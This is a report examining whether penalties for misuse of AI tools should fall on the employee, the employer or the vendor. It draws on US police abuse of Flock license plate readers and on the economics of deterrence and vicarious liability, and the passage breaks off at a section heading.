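# Punishing individual users or their organizations for misuse of AI tools: evidence from police discipline

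## The choice between punishing the user and punishing the organization

When an employee misuses an artificial intelligence tool at work, the penalty can fall on the employee, the employer, or both. The operator is the employee who uses the tool. The institution is the organization that employs the operator and provides the tool, such as a police department, city, law firm or company. An individual sanction penalizes the operator through suspension, firing, loss of a professional license, damages or prosecution. Institutional liability is the institution's legal duty to pay for or correct misuse by its operators. The vendor, the company that makes or sells the tool, can also be penalized. US police departments offer the best-documented record of how such penalties work. Many recent cases involve officers who used license plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles in a searchable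 database, to follow people they knew. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026), a running tally by the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, lists dozens of these cases.

One of these officers worked in Menasha, a small city in Wisconsin. In October 2025, off duty and at home, he used his department credentials to search for his ex-girlfriend's cars on the nationwide camera network of Flock Safety, one of the largest vendors of license plate readers. He entered "welfare" checks as his reason, according to NBC 26's *Former Menasha officer jailed after Flock misuse conviction*. Pulley (2026), in *Menasha PD hired a wandering officer*, counted five searches in eight days from the criminal complaint. Holmes (2026), in *Menasha officer sentenced for abusing Flock as statewide reckoning continues*, counted seven, covering between 15,234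 and 92,702 cameras. The woman complained to police in nearby Appleton, which led to his arrest in January 2026. He resigned, and in August he pleaded no contest to misconduct in office. The judge gave him six months in jail, three years' probation and a $250 fine, and barred him from police work, according to WTAQ's *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex* (2026). The jail term was double what the prosecution and defense had jointly proposed.

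The police chief, the department and the city could also have answered for the searches. The chief oversaw the officer's hiring. A sheriff's office had forced the officer out of an earlier job in 2024 and flagged him in a state database that every Wisconsin police agency can check, but Menasha hired him anyway. The chief resigned in March 2026, though Pulley reports no connection. The department could face closer oversight or lose the tool, and a victim could sue the city for damages. A Wisconsin attorney told Pulley that such a suit "would not be easy". State law protects cities well, so the victim would have to prove more than negligence, for instance that the department had knowingly ignored the misuse. The officer had searched from home on his own phone, which could make this harder to prove.

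Menasha's city council voted in September 2026 to end its contract with Flock Safety, the vendor (NBC 26, *Menasha Common Council votes to terminate contract with Flock Safety*). But according to The Center Square, the new police chief gave Flock's conduct toward other towns as the reason and did not cite the officer's searches. Contracts that fine a vendor are rare. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* describes one in the Chicago suburb of Arlington Heights, with penalties of $22,000 to $70,000 per incident of unauthorized access. That clause covers outside agencies that get into the town's data, but not abuse by the town's own officers.

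In Menasha, the operator bore almost all of the punishment for the searches. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, thinks operators should bear it. He told the Washington Post that the company cannot change human nature but can make users know that "if you use this tool, you will be held accountable" (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michael Soyfer, an attorney at the Institute for Justice, which sues cities over these cameras, blames the system itself. He argues that any system that lets every officer see people's movements without a warrant will predictably produce stalkers. Punishing enough operators should reduce the number of cases if Langley is right, but if Soyfer is right, new offenders will keep appearing until institutions have a reason to restrict access.

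A single case rarely settles whether to punish the user or the organization, because the same facts can support either. In Shively, Kentucky, police arrested an officer in August 2026 for searching the Flock camera system 2,048 times for two vehicles linked to the mother of his child. In *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*, the CNN reporter Morales wrote that the chief asked the public not to judge the department by "the poor decisions made by one officer". Yet the searches ran from January into May, and WDRB (2026) reported that the department had been auditing Flock use every 90 days, so at least one audit should have come due while he was still searching. The investigation began only when the department switched on a new automated audit tool.

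The practical question is which penalties, and on whom, would reduce misuse. This is separate from who deserves blame and who should compensate the victim. A jail term can be just without deterring other officers, and a department can fully compensate a victim through a settlement without changing how it operates.

### Deliberate abuse and careless use

Misuse means using a tool for a forbidden purpose, which is abuse, or using it without the checks that its rules require. The Menasha officer is a clear example of abuse, since he told investigators that he knew the searches were wrong. Abuse does not require malice. The Marshall Project describes a San Francisco officer under investigation for using license plate readers to look for his wife's stolen car. Although the theft was real, the search may have broken the department's rules on conflicts of interest.

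The other form of misuse is careless use, in which the operator has a legitimate purpose but acts on the tool's output without verifying it. Holmes reports that officers in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped a woman at gunpoint because the Flock system wrongly linked her car to a homicide investigation. The Milwaukee Police Department blamed its own personnel, who had failed to remove the car from the system, rather than Flock. Brookfield's chief defended the officers who made the stop.

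Deciding whom to punish is harder for the Brookfield stop than for the Menasha searches. One person left a bad entry in place, officers in another department acted on it, and none of them meant harm. Whether the officers at the roadside misused the tool depends on whether their rules told them to confirm the entry before drawing their guns. Abuse and carelessness also differ in who benefits. An officer who stalks an ex-girlfriend does nothing for the department, which has good reason to stop it once it knows. Skipping a check saves time for both the officer and the department, so the department has some reason to tolerate the habit until something goes wrong. A penalty that works against abuse may therefore do little against carelessness, and vice versa.

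### In what sense a license plate reader is an AI tool

The first license plate reader dates from 1976, but the devices became common in policing only over the last 20 years or so. Each is a camera that photographs passing plates and stores the sightings in a database, as The Marshall Project explains. AI image recognition software turns each photograph into a plate number that officers can search for. Flock's cameras also record the vehicle's color and other characteristics, according to Morales. Human readers could not do this around the clock for tens of thousands of cameras, so without the software officers would have almost nothing to search.

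When an officer abuses the system, however, the recognition software has usually worked as intended, and the misconduct is the officer's decision to search for personal reasons. This problem is older than the cameras. A decade ago, The Marshall Project recalls, the Associated Press found hundreds of instances of officers looking up romantic partners, neighbors, journalists and business associates in confidential police databases. The cameras add a record of a car's location over time. They do not follow a car continuously as a GPS tracker does, but they come closer to it as towns install more cameras and share more of their data.

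Studies of database abuse and police discipline apply quite directly to an officer who looks up a former partner's license plate. But the stalking cases provide little evidence about tools whose output is itself the hazard, such as face recognition software that picks out the wrong suspect or a chatbot that invents a court decision. Those failures fall under careless use, where the AI's accuracy matters a great deal.

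### The path of a police misconduct case

A misconduct case against a US police officer usually passes through a complaint or audit, an internal investigation, a finding, a penalty and an appeal. A lawsuit or prosecution can run alongside it at any point.

A case starts when someone outside the department complains or someone inside notices the misuse. In Menasha, the ex-girlfriend complained. In Kenosha County, Wisconsin, a sheriff's lieutenant spotted unusual searches and confronted the deputy responsible, according to Holmes. Supervisors can spot such searches because the system keeps an audit log of who used the tool, when, and for what stated reason.

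The department then investigates its own officer, often through an internal affairs unit, though an outside agency may investigate instead. Investigators also have access to the tools. In July 2026, prosecutors charged a Milwaukee internal affairs detective with misusing Flock. Holmes notes that the detective had earlier helped investigate another officer's misuse of it.

Investigators sustain a complaint when they conclude that it is true and that the conduct broke the rules, and they sustain few. The law professor Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, cites a review in which investigators sustained fewer than 2 percent of excessive-force complaints in Philadelphia, and he notes low rates in most other cities too. A logged search ought to be easier to prove than a disputed use of force, because the log shows that the officer ran the plate. But the officer supplies the reason for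 the search, so someone still has to check it. In Shively, the reason was a narcotics investigation that did not exist.

Once investigators sustain a complaint, the chief or sheriff normally sets the penalty. For searches on current or former partners, the Institute for Justice lists a temporary suspension in Revere, Massachusetts, a demotion with unpaid suspension in Porter County, Indiana, and a firing in Little Rock, Arkansas, over 28 searches in ten days. Some officers resign before the chief or sheriff decides. The Kenosha deputy left with severance pay, and prosecutors later charged him with two felonies. A resignation also lets an officer look for work at another department, as the Menasha officer had done. Pulley cites a large study of Florida police, published in the Yale Law Journal, which found that officers fired by one department were more likely than rookies and never-fired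 officers to lose their next job or to draw a complaint about their moral character.

An officer can appeal the penalty. Under a union contract or state law, the appeal often goes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker reviews the discipline and issues a ruling that usually binds the department. The arbitrator may uphold the penalty, reduce it, or order the department to reinstate a fired officer.

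Criminal cases proceed separately from internal discipline. The Shively department arrested its officer the day after the audit tool flagged him, and suspended him without pay while the criminal and internal investigations continued. Criminal penalties vary widely. The Menasha officer got six months in jail for a handful of searches. Holmes reports that a Milwaukee officer whom prosecutors accused of more than 170 searches pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received 12 months' probation. Charniak (2026) reports in *Former officer denied bid to stay out of jail during appeal* that the Menasha officer's lawyer made a similar comparison when he asked for his client's release during an appeal, and that the judge refused.

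A victim can also sue, most often under Section 1983, the federal statute that allows suits against officials and local governments for violating people's rights. A court doctrine called qualified immunity blocks many such claims against individual officers. One suit can name nearly everyone involved. In October 2026 a Georgia man alleged that sheriff's deputies had tracked his car while he was suing the sheriff (Torpey, 2026, *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him*). The defendants are the sheriff, the county, two named employees, three unidentified users of Flock's camera system, and Flock itself.

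### Policing as a test case

Police discipline is useful evidence mostly because outsiders can see it. Pulley could quote the internal email in which a sheriff's captain explained why the office was pushing the future Menasha officer out. A private firm would have kept such an email in a personnel file. Researchers have also studied complaints, penalties and repeat offenders in cities such as Chicago and Philadelphia, which provides data on stages of discipline that other industries hardly measure. The tools also keep logs. A Flock spokesperson told The Marshall Project that nobody can change them after the fact, and some local governments publish theirs.

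The largest limit of the comparison is job protection. Most private employees in the United States work at will, meaning that their employer can fire them without giving a reason, but police officers generally cannot be fired that way. Schanzenbach counts forty-five states that require or allow collective bargaining with police unions, and twenty with a special bill of rights for officers under investigation. Civil service laws also restrict firing, demotion and transfer. Even when a city settles a civil rights case by accepting a consent decree, a set of reforms that a court enforces, the decree regularly states that it does not override the union contract.

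Police officers should have more to fear from being fired than most workers. Schanzenbach finds that they earn more than comparable workers, stay in their jobs unusually long and build up generous pensions, all of which they risk by misconduct. But he also finds that departments rarely remove officers they know to be a problem. The Institute for Justice reports that nearly all the officers on its list of license plate cases faced charges and lost their jobs. However, the list draws on media reports and public records, so officers who received a private reprimand are the least likely to appear on it. The Institute itself warns that some cases probably get resolved quietly.

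Unlike a company, a city also pays damages out of public funds, so no owner loses profit. Schanzenbach cites a Washington Post analysis of the 25 largest police and sheriff's departments, which found 1,200 officers with five or more settlement payouts. A company that kept paying for the same employee would have a motive to fire that person and would usually be free to do so. A private employer is also normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, does not apply to cities sued under Section 1983.

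Criminal law, by contrast, exposes police to an additional charge, misconduct in public office, which was the charge in Menasha and applies only to people who hold public positions. A hospital clerk or bank employee who looked up a former partner would face charges under other laws, such as those on computer access or privacy, or perhaps only dismissal. The findings about arbitration apply best to other unionized public workplaces, such as schools and government agencies, and least well to law firms and software companies, where a manager can fire an employee the same day.

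## How a penalty on the employee or the employer is supposed to deter

A penalty deters an operator only if the operator expects it to arrive, and a misconduct case can end at any stage before that. Economists express the combined threat as an expected penalty:

*expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance that the employer imposes a penalty × chance that the penalty survives appeal × cost of the penalty to the operator*

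The result is the average cost of one episode of misuse, counting all the episodes that nobody ever punishes.

Suppose an officer who is thinking about tracking a former partner faces a 5 percent chance that anyone discovers the searches, a 50 percent chance that the department then fires the officer, and a loss of $300,000 in pay and pension from the firing. These three figures are assumptions, but the reversal rate is real. Fired officers at large US departments have won reversals in 24 percent of cases, so the firing has a 76 percent chance of standing. The expected penalty is then $5,700.

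| Scenario | Discovery (assumed) | Firing (assumed) | Survives appeal | Cost of lost job (assumed) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 50% | 76% | $300,000 | $5,700 |
| No reversals | 5% | 50% | 100% | $300,000 | $7,500 |
| More discovery | 50% | 50% | 76% | $300,000 | $57,000 |

Ending every reversal would add $1,800 to the expected penalty, about a third. Raising discovery to 50 percent would multiply the expected penalty by ten, because a 5 percent chance can increase proportionally far more than a 76 percent chance. This ranking depends on the assumption that discovery is rare. In a department that already discovered half of all misuse, ending reversals would add $18,000. The factors can also affect one another. A chief who expects an arbitrator to reinstate an officer may not bother to fire the officer, so reversals may weaken the threat by more than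 the table shows.

Losing the job costs some operators much more than others. An officer who quickly finds work at another department, as the Menasha officer once did, loses much less than $300,000. The possibility of a criminal conviction adds a separate expected penalty, which has its own probability and which an arbitrator cannot overturn.

### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker gave this arithmetic its theory in an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected benefit as

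*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* is the punishment converted into money, *Y* is the offender's income, including any psychological gain from the offense, and *U* measures how much the offender values a given income. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the expected benefit, so fewer people offend. In the officer's case, *p* combines discovery, firing and survival on appeal.

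The formula alone does not imply that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, though officials often say that it matters more. A 50 percent chance of discovery followed by a suspension that costs the officer $30,000 produces the same $5,700 as a 5 percent chance followed by a $300,000 firing, so the two threats are equal to someone indifferent to risk. Becker showed that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage only if offenders like taking risks. If they dislike risk, raising the punishment deters more. He cited estimates for seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, and inferred that offenders prefer risk.

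The law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997) suggest a simpler explanation in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, which is that people may not calculate expected values at all. Evidence on crime suggests that a small but likely penalty deters people more than a large but unlikely one. On both explanations, a department would do better to discover more misuse and suspend the offenders than to fire one occasionally.

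Becker also derived the opposite advice. Catching offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. An employer cannot follow this advice far, because it can do little worse to an employee than fire them. The state can go further, but Arlen and Kraakman list several obstacles: offenders cannot pay huge fines, prison is expensive, and a long sentence for a minor offense that rarely comes to light seems unjust. For example, a court would not sentence an officer to ten years for a handful of searches just because few such officers are caught.

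### The employer's side of the sum

A city can do the same arithmetic. If its police commit two incidents of misuse a year, and each has a 20 percent chance of leading to a $250,000 payout, the city's expected cost is $100,000 a year. An audit tool that costs $40,000 a year and halves the number of incidents would save $50,000 in expected payouts, $10,000 more than it costs. If the chance of a payout is only 5 percent, the expected cost is $25,000 and the tool saves $12,500, so a city that looks only at its budget will not buy it. The tool breaks even when the chance of a payout is 16 percent. These figures are all assumed, and so is the premise that the city minds losing the money, which is doubtful for governments.

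This calculation counts the harm to victims only if they sue successfully. If each incident does $250,000 of harm, the tool prevents $250,000 of harm a year for $40,000, whether or not anybody sues. The standard remedy is to divide the harm by the chance that the employer has to pay, and to set the payout at that higher amount to make up for the cases in which the employer pays nothing. At a 5 percent chance, the payout would be $5 million per successful lawsuit.

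Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm that an employee causes. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes 1984) explains that this would make no difference if employees could pay any judgment in full and bargain with their employers at no cost, because the two sides would divide the risk by contract in the same way whichever of them was legally liable. Vicarious liability matters because these conditions usually don't hold. An employee with $10,000 in savings who causes $1 million of harm can lose only the $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives that employee too little reason to be careful. An employer that owes nothing has no reason to insist on care either.

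The employer and employee will not solve this problem by private agreement. In a later article, *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, Sykes (1988) worked through the $10,000 example with a 10 percent chance of harm. Insuring the employee would cost the employer $100,000 on average, and no employee would give up $100,000 in wages to protect $10,000 in assets. Both are better off without the insurance, even though the victim goes unpaid.

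Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, added reasons for holding employers liable, which Kraakman (1998) summarizes in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*. Employers may know the risks of the work better than their employees do, and can reorganize that work. They may also judge an employee's conduct more accurately than a court can. Outsiders may be unable to work out which employee was responsible. The Georgia lawsuit, for example, includes three unidentified users of the camera system, whom their employer should be able to identify from the audit log.

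Sykes argued in 1984 that employer liability works best when the employer can easily observe what employees do, because it can then set a rule and punish whoever breaks it. Where conduct is hard to observe, employer liability can backfire, because the employer pays the judgment and rarely recovers the money from the employee, who then has less to fear. A police department can easily observe searches of a license plate database, since the log records each one. Careless use may be harder to observe, since a log can show that an officer received an alert without showing whether the officer checked it before pulling a driver over.

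### Personal motives and the limits of employer liability

Employers are not normally vicariously liable for wrongs unrelated to the job, and a jealous officer following an ex-girlfriend seems to fit that description. In his 1988 article, Sykes proposed ignoring the employee's motive in such cases and asking whether the wrong would become less likely if the business closed and the employee stayed out of work. A service station attendant's botched repair could not happen without the station, so the business fully causes it. If the attendant beats his wife and would do so with or without a job, the business does not cause the violence. Making the station pay for it would raise the price of repairs without protecting anyone.

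License plate stalking combines features of the two examples. The officer's jealousy comes from his private life, and he might have followed the woman in his own car even if he had no badge. But he could not have searched a nationwide network of cameras without his department's credentials. On Sykes's test, the job fully causes the search but only partly causes the stalking. Sykes adds that employer liability can make sense even for a wrong that the job does not cause, if the employer can easily prevent it. A police department can at least review its own search log to help prevent this kind of stalking.

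Kraakman notes that an employer's liability may depend on the employee's motive, specifically whether the employee acted at least partly for the employer's benefit. An officer searching for an ex-girlfriend would not meet that test. The question does not arise when the AI system itself causes the harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes treating AI systems as agents whose human or corporate principals are responsible for them, partly because this would push the principals to select, train and monitor them carefully. She argues that an AI agent cannot go on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's private detour, because it exists only to perform its assigned tasks. Human operators can go on a frolic, and abuse of a tool is close to a pure example.

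### When a penalty on the employee adds something

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that even when the employer already pays for the full harm, the state should also punish the employee if the harshest penalty the firm can impose is too weak to change what the employee does.

They illustrate the point with a job in which an accident would do $500,000 of harm. A careful employee has a 1 percent chance of causing the accident, and a careless one has a 4 percent chance. Care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worth taking. The employee will accept the job only if it leaves them at least $30,000 after the cost of that effort. The firm's worst punishment is to withhold the whole wage after an accident. To leave a careful employee with $30,000 on average, it must set the wage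 at $32,323. But a careless employee will still collect that wage 96 percent of the time, for an average of $31,030. The employee is therefore about $1,000 better off being careless, even though they could lose a year's wages and the firm is liable for all the harm.

If the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the firm has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate for the risk of the fine. A careless employee then averages $28,000, less than the $30,000 a careful one averages. Accidents become rarer, so the firm's total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the firm's liability by the amount of the fine, to $400,000, so that the two payments together equal the harm.

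Polinsky and Shavell describe an employer that cannot punish enough, and this condition fits the police cases well. Once an officer has left, as in Menasha and Kenosha County, the department can no longer threaten to fire them, and only a criminal court can impose a serious penalty. Polinsky and Shavell also note that firing may hurt little when other jobs are available. Employees may also expect to escape blame because they can hide what they did or because they work in a team, so the penalty has to be larger still.

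Their model concerns accidents, though, and abuse is deliberate. Arlen and Kraakman point out that this changes one of the conclusions. Firms must compensate employees for the risk of being fined for an honest mistake, but they have no reason to compensate them for the risk of punishment for a deliberate wrong, which employees can avoid by not committing it. The employer's liability for abuse should therefore equal the full harm, with no deduction for the operator's fine. The deduction does make sense for careless use, which is closer to the original model.

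For carelessness, Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only if they fell below a set standard of care, while holding the firm liable for every accident. Employees would have a strong reason to meet the standard because doing so would spare them punishment. For an AI tool, the standard could be a required check, such as confirming a license plate by eye before a stop. The rule's weakness is that courts or investigators may sometimes punish operators who did make the check, which could make operators overcautious or lead them to stop using a tool that helps them.

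Polinsky and Shavell also argue against making the firm pay more than the harm, because it is already doing what it can to control its employees. They allow an exception when the firm sometimes escapes liability, in which case the penalty should be the harm divided by the chance that the firm pays. In a footnote they concede that greater liability could also lead a firm to spend more on monitoring. This matters for AI tools, where the employer's main decision may be how closely to monitor employees.

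### How liability can discourage monitoring

In the city's calculation, the audit tool only reduced misuse, but a real audit also produces evidence. Arlen (1994) first argued, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, that employer liability can therefore lead employers to monitor less. Monitoring lowers an employer's expected liability by preventing some misconduct, but raises it by making the remaining misconduct more likely to be discovered.

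Arlen and Kraakman give a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each violation, so the firm expects to pay one sanction. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half sanctions. Monitoring prevents two violations but leaves the firm worse off, even before counting the cost of the monitoring. Increasing the sanction does not help, because the amount the firm expects to pay rises in the same proportion with or without monitoring.

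Monitoring does not always increase the firm's expected payment. If it reduced violations from five to two and raised detection only to one in three, the expected payment would fall from one sanction to two thirds of a sanction. But the firm would save only a third of a sanction by preventing three violations, so it would still tend to monitor less than it should.

The city's audit tool can fail in the same way. Suppose it halves the incidents but makes the remaining ones easier to prove, raising the assumed chance of a payout from 20 to 30 percent. The city then expects to pay $75,000 in damages plus $40,000 for the tool, or $115,000 in all, compared with $100,000 without the tool.

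The strength of this effect depends on whether ignorance protects the employer. If a victim has to show that the department knowingly ignored the misuse, as may be the case in Wisconsin, a department has a defense if it never audits, or if it audits and punishes the misuse it finds. It is most exposed if it finds misuse and does nothing. Ignorance protects a department less where the local government publishes the log.

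Arlen and Kraakman also warn that employees may not believe anyone is watching. Their example is a brokerage that records its dealers' phone calls. A dealer cannot tell whether anyone listens to the recordings, and has good reason to doubt it if listening could only produce evidence against the firm. Likewise, an officer who knows that the system logs every search will think discovery more likely only if they believe someone reads the log.

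Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make liability lighter for firms that monitor, investigate and report. If a firm that fails to monitor owes a sanction of twice the cost of monitoring, and a firm that monitors owes nothing, then monitoring is cheaper. Arlen and Kraakman would still penalize firms that fulfill these duties, by an amount equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, but would charge more to firms that neglect them. Even a well-behaved firm would then have a reason to prevent misconduct in other ways, such as screening employees or limiting their opportunities. The US sentencing guidelines for organizations have followed a similar pattern since 1991, although Arlen and Kraakman consider the guidelines' incentives inadequate.

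A discount for monitoring is hard to apply because a court or regulator has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough. Shively's police department might have earned a discount for its regular audits, although an officer there misused the system for months. Arlen and Kornhauser, writing in ProMarket, oppose any rule that exempts a company because it has a compliance program. A program can look effective while line managers reward people for ignoring it. Arlen and Kornhauser would keep the company liable and offer substantial rewards for reporting misconduct and identifying the people responsible. Coffee (2022) likewise wants leniency only in return for objective conduct that deters.

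Very harsh penalties on the organization can also reduce monitoring. Hamdani and Klement make this argument about professional firms, against the background of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse after its conviction. Police departments rarely close because of misconduct, but a rule that took the cameras away from any department with a proven case of stalking could also reduce monitoring, because it would give every supervisor a reason to avoid finding one.

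Part of the case for strict employer liability is that it raises the price of products whose production harms people, so customers buy fewer of them. This doesn't apply to a police department, which sells nothing. Kraakman reports an argument by Larry Kramer and Sykes that, for this reason, it may be better to make a city pay only when it failed to take reasonable precautions than to hold it strictly liable.

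### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, applies the idea to AI in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review). He criticizes a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable for securities violations committed with their tools unless they took reasonable preventive steps. He argues that a brokerage with its own compliance team can control the risk at lower cost than a developer that would have to anticipate every possible violation by every user. He accepts that suing one obvious defendant would save legal costs, but thinks the poorer incentives would outweigh the saving.

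His argument is persuasive for a general-purpose model, whose developer knows little about how a particular brokerage uses it. But a company that sells license plate readers knows what police are allowed to use the database for, and it can build one automated check for all its customers, like the one that flagged the Shively officer. The vendor may therefore be able to detect suspicious searches at the lowest cost, while the department is better placed to find out whether the case an officer cited exists.

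The operator can prevent abuse most easily, by not running the search. If ease of prevention were all that mattered, only the operator would be liable for abuse. But the theory also requires the liable party to respond to the threat, and an operator facing an expected penalty of $5,700 may not. The difference in effort is smaller for careless use, because the officer has to spend time manually checking every alert, and removing outdated entries from the system may take the department less effort.

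### The case for punishing the operator

Three arguments for individual penalties do not depend on who can pay. They concern blame, intent and employers that do not respond to money.

The taxpayers who would fund a settlement had no part in an officer's choice to stalk someone. This is a strong reason to punish the officer, but the department may also deserve blame. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that corporations can themselves deserve condemnation because they have identities in the community distinct from those of their owners and employees. A department can also be at fault in the ordinary sense, for instance through careless hiring.

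The case for penalizing individuals is stronger when misuse is intentional, on grounds of deterrence as well as blame. Arlen and Kraakman observe that if everyone were rational and able to pay, the law could deter intentional wrongs by making each person bear the full cost of their own misconduct, and employer liability would mostly be unnecessary. This also assumes that misconduct is discovered, which is the first assumption to fail. The argument from intent does little to justify individual penalties for careless use.

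The remaining argument for penalizing individuals is that some employers, perhaps including cities, treat damages as a routine expense, so only a penalty on a person will change anything. But the operator's expected penalty depends heavily on the employer, which usually decides how hard to look for misuse and whether to fire. An employer that does not care about payouts may not care about finding offenders either, and then individual penalties will be rare. Victims and prosecutors can partly make up for this, as they did in Menasha. Coffee agrees that corporate executives can be deterred, but argues that the guilty ones are hard to identify and prosecute, and that a main purpose of corporate liability is to give the company a reason to turn them in. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012) concludes that optimal deterrence of corporate crime generally requires penalties on both the individual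 and the company.

All of this assumes that operators weigh risks, which seems doubtful for someone acting out of jealousy. Becker did not think his theory required "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". It needs only enough people to offend less when the risk rises. Arlen and Kornhauser are more skeptical, citing psychological studies in which people make most ethical decisions quickly, emotionally and without conscious deliberation, then judge their own conduct in ways that let them keep thinking of themselves as ethical. An officer who tells himself he is only checking on an ex-girlfriend's welfare would fit this description. Arlen and Kornhauser still favor detection, because they think the threat must be obvious to work and that governments must therefore reliably detect and punish most offenders.

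The theory was built for crimes that benefit the company, where employees can feel loyal while breaking the law. It fits an officer who skips a check to save the department time better than it fits an officer who stalks someone for his own ends.

The police cases suggest that officers acting out of jealousy can still weigh the risk of getting caught. The Menasha and Shively officers both entered false reasons for their searches, so they had thought about who might read the log. They went ahead anyway, either because the search was worth the risk to them or because they thought the risk was small. Perhaps no realistic penalty would deter an officer who thought the search was worth the risk. But both men searched more than once, and an officer who thought the risk was small might have stopped if the department had questioned his first false entry.

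## How misuse of license plate readers is discovered

The chance of discovery is the only factor in the expected penalty that nobody has measured. Although the system logs every search, some officers searched for the same car hundreds or thousands of times before anyone asked why.

### What a search leaves in the log

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to an August 2026 Washington Post investigation by Drew Harwell, Douglas MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer (also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*). Officers can search without a plate number, for example by looking for any white minivan with bumper stickers. They can also put a car on a "hot list" that alerts them whenever a camera detects it.

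Flock used to keep sightings for a month by default. In August 2026 it announced that it would cut the default to one week, though each agency can still choose its own period, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). The Utah broadcaster KSL found that some agencies in the state keep the data for seven days and others for up to nine months.

Each agency decides which employees get a login. The people accused of misuse include dispatchers, a 911 director and an intelligence analyst as well as sworn officers. Users can type in a plate without a warrant and see where cameras have recorded the car, including those of other agencies that share their data.

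The reasons users type into the audit log are often worthless. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice, the law firm that publishes *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la", and nobody noticed. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports reasons such as "LMAO" and "idk". In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85 percent of searches had one-word reasons and less than 3 percent had a link to a criminal case.

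An officer who enters a vague reason such as "stolen" may well be looking for a stolen car, so a reviewer needs evidence beyond the log to tell honest searches from dishonest ones. A case number helps only if somebody checks it. KSL reported that a Utah detective entered the number of a case that had already closed to look up the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing.

Logs can also name the wrong person. Prosecutors charged an Indianapolis officer with tracking his ex-wife more than 1,000 times on a colleague's login. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. Some logins also keep working after an employee leaves. State investigators accuse a former sheriff's employee in Effingham County, Georgia, of searching the system more than 60 times in three weeks after he had left, according to *Flock camera abuse allegations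 mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026).

The website HaveIBeenFlocked.com collects the logs that some local governments publish, so that drivers can see who has searched for their plates. Drivers elsewhere usually have no way to find out.

### Two counts of the known cases

The Post's reporters analyzed thousands of pages of court documents and internal police reports and interviewed seven alleged victims. They found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom the authorities had charged with or accused of using license plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In other cases, the authorities did not specify the target. Forty-six of the cases involved Flock's system, and the rest involved competing products.

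Flock replied that misusers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 who were caught are about one in 3,000 users. The share who have misused the system is at least that high, because the count leaves out anyone who was never caught. The cases span several years, so one in 3,000 is not an annual rate.

The Institute for Justice keeps two tallies, and the Post took some of its cases from the Institute, so the counts overlap. The Institute's stalking list includes only cases that conclusively involve a romantic interest. It had 14 cases earlier in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*, and 90 by mid-November. Many entries are allegations that no court has tested.

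The Institute's database is broader. It covers any misuse of fixed, always-on license plate readers that the Institute finds in media reports or public records, but not readers mounted on vehicles, speed cameras, red-light cameras or toll cameras. It sorts incidents into four types:

- stalking of a partner, a romantic rival or a family member
- errors, in which a camera misread a plate or an officer misread the data
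- non-law-enforcement use, which is personal or unspecified
- other misuse, such as unauthorized data sharing

Incidents vary greatly in size. Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers in July 2026, and each officer counts as one incident. The 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data by out-of-state agencies also count as one incident.

The database held more than 140 incidents when the Institute launched it on August 12, 2026, 197 by September 2, and 279 by mid-October. Much of the growth comes from older misuse. Many entries describe searches from 2024 and 2025 that agencies discovered only in the summer of 2026, after Flock released an automated audit tool and reporters began asking questions.

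Jarrett (2026) counted 170 incidents in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*, and a third of them (57) were in Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the US population. Georgia officers may misuse the cameras more than others do. But Georgia is also one of at least eight states that have made such misuse a crime, and its state investigators have repeatedly taken up cases, so the authorities there may just be looking harder.

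### Who raised the alarm

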